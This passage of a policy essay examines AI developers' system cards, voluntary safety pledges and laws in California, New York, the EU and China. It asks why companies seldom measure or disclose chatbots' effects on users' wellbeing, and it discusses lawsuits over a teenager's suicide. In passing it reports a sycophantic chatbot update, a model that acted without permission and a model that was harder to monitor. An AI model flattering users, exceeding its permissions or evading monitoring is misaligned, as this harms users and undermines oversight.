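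A company can treat less severe harms less strictly without ignoring them, which weakens the argument from severity. Google DeepMind now does this for weapons. In April 2026 it introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. A model that reaches the tracked level for weapons needs a review of the remaining risk before release, but not the full safety case that the higher level requires. Google DeepMind has said it may add such levels for other risks. The same structure could cover emotional reliance or the reinforcement of delusions.

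The existing thresholds are not especially clear either. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed one, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. One of Anthropic's thresholds is numerical and requires AI to advance as far in one year as it otherwise would in two. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase. But Anthropic can count this threshold as met based on a forecast, and did so in November. If a forecast is enough to trigger a threshold for AI research, imprecision alone is a poor reason not to set thresholds for users.

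A limit on behaviour would be easiest to justify where a reply is bad for almost anyone, such as one that encourages a delusion. It would still need a test of adequate size. Suppose a company decides to hold back any model that fails such a test at least two percentage points more often than the model it replaces. If both models actually fail 5% of the time, chance alone will sometimes produce a gap that large:

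| Independent conversations per model | Chance of holding back an equally safe model |
|---|---|
| 200 | About 21% |
| 1,000 | About 2% |
| 5,000 | Almost zero |

With only 200 conversations, the company would hold back about one in five equally safe models, and engineers would soon stop taking the rule seriously. With 5,000, the rule would be workable. A company could also rerun the test before deciding, or let a named executive approve the release, provided they published their reasons.

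The case for adding such a rule depends most on how companies behave without one, and their record is mixed. Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt before releasing Fable 5.1 because its experts disliked some replies about self-harm, although no threshold required it to. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna despite much worse results on emotional reliance among teenagers. It may have had good reasons, such as improvements elsewhere or other safeguards in the app, but no policy required it to state those reasons.

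A release rule would do less about slow effects such as loneliness, because the company can't measure them in a model that nobody has used yet. It wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update either, unless OpenAI had also been testing for sycophancy.

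## Why developers disclose some things and not others

Companies choose most of what goes into their cards, but in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, gave a reason to expect companies to disclose even results that look bad. If customers know that a company has information about its product, they will treat silence as bad news. The company with the best results publishes them to stand out, which makes the others' silence look worse, until nearly all have published.

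Suppose three companies, A, B and C, sell chatbots, and each has measured whether its users become lonelier over six months. Customers who knew the results would pay $30 a month for A's chatbot, $20 for B's and $10 for C's. If some companies withhold their results and customers can't tell them apart, customers will pay each of them the average for that group.

| Still silent | Price for a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
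|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | $20 | A, which gets $30 |
| B and C | $15 | B, which gets $20 |
| C | $10 | Nobody |

C gains nothing by hiding its result, because customers can work it out.

### Why the argument fails for users' wellbeing

The argument works only if customers know that companies have results to publish and trust what they publish, and if publishing is easy. These conditions hold fairly well for a public benchmark, which anyone can rerun through the API, but much less well for data on users' wellbeing.

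An outsider can't repeat Anthropic's survey of Claude users without access to those users and their logs. Even ordinary safety claims are hard to verify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, assumes that official reports are truthful because the institute can't check them independently. Companies also write their own survey questions, so company A's loneliness figure might not be comparable with company B's. If customers can't tell a careful study from a flattering one, company A may not get its $30.

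Customers also rarely know which results a company has. Before Anthropic published its survey in December 2026, few outsiders could have taken its silence as bad news, because few knew the survey existed. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how this uncertainty protects companies with bad results. Suppose there are now six companies, two of each quality, and only one of each pair has measured its users' loneliness. The A and B that have results publish them. The other four stay silent: three that never measured, worth $30, $20 and $10, and the C that did, worth $10. Customers pay each of them the average, $17.50, so the C with a bad result earns $7.50 more per customer by hiding it.

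Writing up a finished study costs less than running it, but publishing it can lead to lawsuits and bad press, which cost more than the write-up.

Even when all three conditions hold, people may not draw the right conclusion from silence. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin let some participants reveal or hide a number while others guessed it. The guessers were not suspicious enough of those who hid it. Chatbot users, many of whom pay nothing and have never opened a system card, are unlikely to be more suspicious.

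### What companies gain by publishing

Companies have other reasons to publish, and reputation is the easiest to observe. The July 2026 edition of the index gave these grades:

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D | Yes |
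| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | D− | No |

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Answering counts towards the grade and gives the reviewers more to credit, so this pattern doesn't necessarily show a penalty for silence. For the first time, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, though the reviewers had more serious complaints about it, including reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of minors.

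Ratings can make companies disclose more. Many added to or clarified their disclosures after receiving provisional scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. But companies tend to disclose what raters ask about, and none of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index calls for a measure of how products affect users. A company that published a rigorous study of loneliness would have no obvious way to earn credit for it in the index. The institute acknowledges that the index's section on current harms relies mainly on benchmarks and documented incidents, and probably understates harms such as AI-associated psychosis and the erosion of users' independent thinking. The reviewers did, however, count alleged wrongful deaths against OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

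Business customers probably influence the cards too. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades as a matter of vendor governance. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model has good reason to ask about prompt injection and false statements, which could cost it money, but less reason to ask whether people who use the developer's own chat app are becoming isolated. That would help explain why the cards cover prompt injection and false statements in more detail, though there is little direct evidence of what these customers demand. The one experiment on whether more detailed cards attract downloads had mixed results.

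Employees can pressure a company to disclose by resigning or speaking out. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, said publicly after GPT-4o's launch that the company's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A company that expects a finding to leak may prefer to publish it first, with its own explanation. This pressure depends on whether employees feel able to speak. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies, and the index's reviewers found that OpenAI's record did not match its policy.

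Companies may also hope to influence regulation, since lawmakers can base a legal requirement on an existing document. The institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests they were preparing for the law at least as much as volunteering. Openness doesn't guarantee support for regulation. The reviewers rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind well above most companies on information sharing but considered both more hostile to safety rules than Anthropic.

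### Findings as evidence in court

A bad result can be used in a lawsuit against the company that found it. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had spent hours a day talking to ChatGPT and died by suicide that April. Their lawyers drew heavily on OpenAI's records. According to Fortune (2025), the company's systems had classified 377 messages as self-harm content. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the lawyers describe Adam's decline as a pattern that "OpenAI's own systems tracked but never stopped".

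The Raines' lawyers also used the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI had published on 7 August, less than three weeks before the Raines sued. According to PPC Land's summary of the lawyers' account, the card showed that GPT-4o handled 100% of single prompts about self-harm correctly but only 73.5% of longer conversations. Tech Policy Press reports that they argued this "critical defect" became apparent only when the card came out. OpenAI had tested for the problem and published the result, which the lawyers could then use to argue that the earlier testing had been inadequate.

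Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports the family's claim, in an amended complaint of October 2025, that OpenAI weakened its protections two months before Adam's death. The lawyers based this claim partly on a revision to OpenAI's public Model Spec. They also cited OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

Detailed chat records can help either side in a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI used the records in its defence, arguing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, and that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death.

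The Raines' suit is now one of many. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be coordinated in February 2026. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a joint leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the coordinated suits numbered 33, as Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports, and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, a classification that would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

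Plaintiffs don't have to rely on what companies publish, because during discovery each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that even defendants who eventually win may first face "expansive discovery into design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments". Florida prosecutors have also subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats of harm, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A settlement can keep such material from coming out at trial. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has settled.

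A company that measures a harm also gives plaintiffs a way to show that it knew about the risk. In a separate federal case over a death, Judge Richard Seeborg noted that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks known to the defendant, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal.

| Choice | Advantage in court | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a bad result | The company can argue that it warned people | Plaintiffs can cite the result immediately |
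| Measure and keep it private | Plaintiffs may never learn of it | Discovery may show that the company knew and said nothing |
| Don't measure | Knowledge is harder to prove | Plaintiffs can argue that the testing was negligent |

Publishing one figure in a document of more than 100 pages does little to warn teenagers, who are unlikely to read it. Not knowing about a risk isn't a complete defence either, because a developer can be accused of testing too little. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI had done a week of testing instead of months because it wanted to beat Google.

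In the six-company example, a company would still prefer not to know its quality if a bad result carried a high enough legal cost. A company that measures before it knows its quality has an equal chance of earning $30, earning $20, or hiding a bad result and earning $17.50. The average is $22.50, compared with $17.50 if it doesn't measure. If a bad result, published or hidden, costs a further $15 per customer in court, the average falls to $17.50 and the company gains nothing by measuring. If the legal cost were any higher, it would do better not to run the study.

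Developers have published unfavorable findings even while facing lawsuits. Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published an estimate of how many users showed signs of a crisis. In October 2026, while dozens of suits were pending, it published GPT-6 Luna's poor emotional reliance scores. Lawsuits may still have prevented other studies, but outsiders can't count studies that companies never ran or never mentioned.

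Reassuring claims also carry legal risks. On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it had no good grounds for claiming its products were safe. The states also object to the description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so (AP, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). These suits give companies a reason to be cautious about admissions, but also to replace words like "safe" with figures and an explanation of how they got them.

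### Revenue, rivals and privacy

A company may not want to find that its most loyal customers are worse off. According to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI knew emotional reliance would bring market dominance, and they point out that its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after it released GPT-4o. This doesn't show that emotional reliance caused the rise, because GPT-4o also brought in customers who wanted help with work or study.

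Revenue is also only loosely tied to use. A subscriber who chats for six hours a day pays the same flat fee as one who chats for ten minutes, and costs more to serve. But attachment can still raise revenue by making people less likely to cancel. If a company had 20 million subscribers paying $20 a month (invented figures), and 1% of them left because a new version of its chatbot encouraged less attachment, it would lose $48 million a year. A published study showing that the old version harmed people would make that loss harder to avoid. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that the conflict between revenue and users' wellbeing is real, because OpenAI released a sycophantic version whose users had come back more often.

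Publishing a failure rate can also make a company look worse than rivals that publish none. Outsiders know about GPT-6 Luna's poor emotional reliance score for users under 18 only because OpenAI reported it. They can't find the same figure for Claude or Gemini, so a headline about the result would mention only OpenAI. Expert readers can correct for this, but most customers don't have experts to interpret a card for them. The index's reviewers, for example, credited Alibaba Cloud for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave and for properly addressing an incident in which one of the models acted without permission.

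Privacy is a sound reason to withhold some data. Records of people in distress are among the most sensitive that a company holds, and someone with an unusual story may be identifiable even without a name. Studying minors is especially risky. The states accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and the plaintiffs in a proposed class action filed the day before the states' suits make a similar complaint. A company that linked teenagers' conversations to surveys of their wellbeing without carefully obtaining consent could face the same accusation.

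Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold transcripts than totals. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis did not identify anyone. A company can withhold results for very small groups and publish the rest, or let outside researchers work with the data under supervision, as Anthropic did in a pilot.

### Voluntary commitments and the late cards of 2025

Governments first encouraged companies to publish by asking for promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised at the White House to publish reports on significant new models, covering safety tests, important limitations, and societal risks such as bias. Eight more companies joined that September. In May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next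 summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to be open about how they applied the frameworks, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

Neither agreement asked companies to measure what happened to users after release, and both left important terms to the companies. Three launches in 2025 showed how much this mattered:

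| Model | Launch | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Google published a short model card about three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | OpenAI published no system card |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | xAI published a model card about six weeks later |

Google called its launch experimental, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Both companies relied on their own judgement of what counted as a significant release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a card, although xAI had not joined the White House agreement and the Seoul text did not clearly require a card for each model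 on launch day.

All three companies have since published more. OpenAI put some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a website in May 2025, and by autumn 2026 it was covering smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna in cards and addenda. Google has kept publishing cards, though thin ones. xAI published cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 later in 2025 and has updated its safety framework, but in 2026 the index's reviewers still found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on AI research capabilities. It is therefore no longer fair to say that OpenAI publishes its cards late, but the companies still differ in what they report.

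Compliance with the Seoul commitments is also uneven. Mistral and Z.ai signed, but the index found in 2026 that neither had published a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have frameworks but have weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

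Breaking a promise can still have consequences. The eight states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as evidence that the company put up a façade of safety. This may discourage companies from breaking promises, but it may also lead them to make fewer or vaguer ones. Promising an annual report on users' wellbeing would be risky for a company if a rival could stay silent without consequences.

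### Are the cards publicity?

Critics conclude from these incentives that cards are a form of advertising. One of the index's reviewers warned that companies' narrow choice of risks invites "safety-washing", in which a company markets its product as safer than the alternatives even though they differ little on the largest risks. The institute also found that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI often didn't match their companies' commercial or political conduct.

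Developers can reply that they publish results they would leave out of an advertisement. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, and Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often in its comparison of agents. But some bad results hurt a company more than others. A warning that a model can break into well-protected systems also shows customers that the model is powerful. The fall in Luna's teenage emotional reliance score has no such advantage, so reporting it is better evidence that the cards aren't only publicity.

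Unlike most advertising, cards also give outsiders information they can check and use against the company. Mowshowitz has used Anthropic's cards to dispute its conclusions, and the Raines' lawyers used OpenAI's in their lawsuit to argue that the company had tested GPT-4o badly. But a company chooses which subjects its card covers, and critics can check only those. A card can therefore give too favourable an impression even if all its figures are accurate.

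The charge is therefore stronger against developers' choice of subjects than against the individual scores. Routine reporting makes that choice harder to abuse. OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance in its standard tests and has published scores for several models, so readers would now suspect a bad result if a score were missing, much as Grossman and Milgrom described. No developer routinely reports effects on users in its cards, so when a card leaves them out, readers can still infer almost nothing about whether the results were bad.

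## What the law requires developers to disclose

xAI broke no law in July 2025 when it released Grok 4 without a model card. A large developer that did the same in California today probably would. Since January 2026 the state has required a public report with each new frontier model. New York will follow in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

These laws concentrate on catastrophes, as the companies' safety frameworks do. A second group of laws, on chatbots, requires safeguards for users and a few reports and figures, some of which go only to an agency. None of the main rules requires developers to measure what happens to their users and publish the results.

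| Rule and start date | Who must comply | What they publish | What they give an authority | Closest item to an effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | A summary of the training data | Model documentation on request, a safety report, serious incidents | Incidents involving death or serious harm to health |
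| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of catastrophic risk, critical incidents | Deaths and injuries in critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same documents | A disclosure statement, critical incidents | Much the same |
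| California's SB 243, January 2026 | Anyone offering a companion chatbot in the state | A protocol for suicidal users | From July 2027, a yearly count of crisis referrals, which the agency posts online | The count of referrals |
| California's SB 1119, mostly July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots, mainly those that admit children | A child safety policy and summaries of audits | A fuller summary of each audit | An assessment of psychological harm to children, which can stay private |

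### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to the firms that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office can enforce these duties from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones.

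Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers, and its chapter on safety and security applies to those with systemic-risk models. The transparency chapter includes a form for the technical documentation, with fields for the model's size, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use, but none for effects on users.

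The safety chapter requires developers to send a Model Report to the AI Office before the model reaches the market, according to the law firm BCLP. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. The Code defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. This definition, like Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation, does not cover a chatbot that isolates a lonely man without anyone intending it.

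The Code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, and they must consider risks to public health and societal wellbeing, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Code's examples include risks to public mental health. If a developer identified emotional reliance as a systemic risk, it would have to estimate how likely and how severe the harm was, decide what level of risk was acceptable, and keep monitoring after release.

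But the developer first judges whether emotional reliance is a systemic risk, and it can argue that it is not. The AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models, and people became attached to companion apps that ran on much weaker ones. Regulators could answer that no earlier app had hundreds of millions of users. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also states that its safety chapter covers models and "not AI systems", although developers should consider the context in which a model will run. An app's notifications and memory are part of the system, and they may affect attachment as much as the model does.

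Incident reports come closest to recording effects on people. The Code gives developers ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, if they know or reasonably suspect that the model contributed. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could qualify. These reports go to the AI Office, not the public. Each report also requires a known case of serious harm, so a slight increase in loneliness across a million users would not be reported.

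### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 is the first American law on the safety of frontier models. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. It requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report. According to Latham & Watkins, the report covers the model's capabilities, intended uses, risk results, outside evaluations and safeguards.

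A developer can put this information in a model card or system card. The leading cards of autumn 2026 therefore have a legal function as well as a voluntary one, but only some chapters do. If OpenAI dropped emotional reliance from its next card, it would break a promise but not SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition requires:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage
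- a single incident
- a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in one year, the developer would have no duty to mention them in its report. They would be 60 separate incidents rather than one incident with more than 50 deaths, and encouraging someone's despair is not clearly among the listed acts.

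Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. According to California Legislature documents, these summaries are confidential, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act close to SB 53, including in its threshold for catastrophic risk, which the original bill had set at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The act still differs from SB 53 in some ways. For example, it gives developers 72 hours to report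 an incident and lets the state's financial services regulator write further rules. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, notes that the act's focus on catastrophe sets it apart from most state AI laws, which deal with matters such as bias and discrimination.

Illinois passed the third such law in July 2026. It goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Starting in 2028, auditors will check whether developers complied with the act. A company could pass without knowing anything about its users' wellbeing, because the act doesn't cover it.

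### California's chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as chatbots that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Since January 2026, the law has required operators to have a protocol for keeping these chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol online.

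From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. The office will post the data. This will be the first regular public count of its kind, but it will be hard to interpret. If a company's count doubles from one year to the next, twice as many users may have been in danger, the product may have twice as many users, or the company may have started showing the notice at weaker signs of distress, which could be good news.

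The number of users would help, but SB 243 limits the report to the listed items. An operator that wanted to disclose that number, or the share of users who called the crisis line, would have to publish it separately. The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but doesn't require them to report the measurements. Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, so two companies' counts may not be comparable.

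SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, adds many more requirements for users under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The text published by CalMatters requires operators, from July 2027, to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. They must summarise the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm". These harms include severe and foreseeable psychological harm to a child from using the product.

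This provision comes closer to an effect measure than any other in these laws, because the harm it covers is a change in the child rather than a bad reply. Operators can probably still meet it with behaviour measures. Under the law, they should cite public benchmarks and describe any other tests, but they don't have to follow real children. The assessment can stay private. The public gets a child safety policy, with a "high-level description" of the protections, and a summary of each independent audit. The first audits are due by January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032.

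One provision does require tests with real people. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests measure users' experience of the features and not the effects on their wellbeing, so a feature could pass if a mother easily finds the setting that limits her son's time, even if he is just as lonely after she uses it.

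SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from using excessive flattery or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, children can use the chatbot for at most two hours a day, and only a parent can change that limit. These rules could make the scores in system cards legally relevant. GPT-6 Luna's 27% failure rate on emotional reliance among under-18s had no automatic consequence in October 2026. If a model got a similar result after July 2027, a prosecutor could use it to argue that the company's measures weren't reasonable.

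The penalties differ too. SB 1119 allows up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, so a violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, however many people the violation affects.

### China's draft rules and the FTC's questions

China has focused more directly on attachment. *Heart meets bot* (Lu, 2026) describes a survey of 8,563 Chinese pupils in which 35.2% said they chatted with AI or confided in it. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, providers would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would have to send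 a safety assessment to the provincial regulator. The assessment would give the state information about users' exposure, such as how long they use the service and how it handles those at high risk. Details may have changed since the draft.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's developer and xAI, to explain how they measure and monitor companion chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers, before and after release. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement. A company that had measured nothing would have to tell the agency so. The FTC can publish a report based on the answers, but it appears not to have done so.

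The FTC's newer investigation is broader. CBS News reported it on 30 September in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive acts, and by mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The agency can use subpoenas to obtain findings that a company has kept private, but most of the documents may never become public.

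### One chatbot under both sets of laws

Suppose people use a general-purpose chatbot for homework, programming and recipes, and many also use it as a companion. Its developer is large, lets teenagers use the chatbot, and trained the model with enough computing power to meet the thresholds in both SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules.

The developer might first argue that its product isn't a companion chatbot, but a court would probably find that both SB 243 and SB 1119 apply. An analysis of SB 243 for the California Legislature does contrast "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with apps explicitly marketed as companions, such as Replika. But the enacted definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it. The exceptions cover bots used *only* for purposes like customer service or technical help, so they wouldn't cover this product. SB 1119 adopts the same definition,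 and legislators named that law after a boy who used ChatGPT.

| From | Published in California | Published in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, protocol for suicidal users | Summary of training data, plus summaries of the safety framework and Model Report if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| July 2027 | Child safety policy | Nothing further |
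| About April 2029 at the latest | Summary of the first child safety audit | Nothing further |

The condition in the EU column comes from the Code, so the document most like a system card may go only to the AI Office. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to people's mental wellbeing and publish a report, but the requirement would apply to this chatbot only if the European Commission designated the product, or its search function, as very large.

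The lonely man from the earlier example would appear in almost none of these disclosures. If he typed that he wanted to die and a crisis notice came up, the notice would add one to California's yearly count. If he only grew lonelier, no document would record it. If he were 15, the developer would have had to consider psychological harm before release and limit his hours of use, and the public could read a general description of how it did so.

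### The case against compulsory disclosure, and the replies

The objection that disclosure costs too much is easiest to answer for large developers, because they already publish most of what the frontier laws require. Legislators also limited duplication by letting a system card serve as the SB 53 report, and an assessment written for another law serve for SB 1119 if it covers much the same ground. Small companies have a stronger objection to SB 243, which has no revenue threshold, but an operator that shows crisis notices can count them at little cost. Following users for six months would cost far more, and none of these laws requires it.

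Developers also worry about trade secrets. Publishing the details of a bioweapons test could help rivals or attackers, so the laws allow redactions and keep some documents from the public. SB 1119 keeps the full audit report confidential even when the attorney general obtains it, explicitly to protect companies' proprietary information. This leaves the public worse off, because outsiders have to trust a summary written by the company. Secrecy is much easier to justify for a model's design than for the number of users whose condition worsened.

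A company can publish every required heading and still reveal little, as happened with many model cards on Hugging Face. Moses (2026) complains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers mostly write the disclosures themselves and that their risk reports have understated threats. More precise rules help only with the subjects they name, while vaguer rules draw complaints that their coverage is unclear. CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, wrote for a business coalition that an early version of SB 1119 left unclear whether duties to "users" included adults. The final version settled the question by referring mostly to children and leaving adults out.

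Supporters of disclosure reply that regulators can't write better rules without evidence. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that SB 53 lets government gather that evidence before committing to rules that may soon be out of date. They also want stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so fast. This is a good defence of reporting on weapons and hacking, but it has a gap on users' wellbeing. A law yields evidence only about what it makes companies report, so ten years of SB 53 reports could leave legislators knowing nothing new about loneliness.

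The last objection is that states shouldn't make these rules. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws. But Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three frontier laws are similar enough to work as a national standard in practice.

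Congress could still override these state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws specifically on model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it. The frontier laws are more vulnerable than the chatbot laws, which regulate a product and how it treats people. The executive order's proposal for Congress to override state laws also exempted child safety. If federal policy prevailed, California could lose its public reports on catastrophic risk but keep its count of crisis referrals.

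## Proposals for reporting effects on users

The main laws don't require measures of effects on users, so a company that wanted to publish them would have to design the report itself. It could borrow from several existing proposals. Most would improve how tests are reported, while a few would add data from real use.

### Fuller reports of each test

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report test results. They sorted the complaints into three groups: outsiders can't repeat the tests, can't find or understand the results, and can't hold anyone responsible for them. They propose a short table for each general-purpose model. For every test, the developer would name the ability tested, the benchmark, the metric and the way it prompted the model. Other rows would cover the languages tested, safety results and risk assessments by outsiders.

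This format makes gaps easy to see because empty fields stay on the page. In the sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, the researchers could list 63 languages and 11 tests of ability, but the rows for safety tests and outside assessments contain only "N.A."

Dhar and colleagues also want each card to link to a form for disputing its claims, name the team that must respond, and give a deadline. A psychiatrist who thought a company's emotional reliance test rewarded the wrong replies could then use the form to object, and the company would have to correct the card if she was right.

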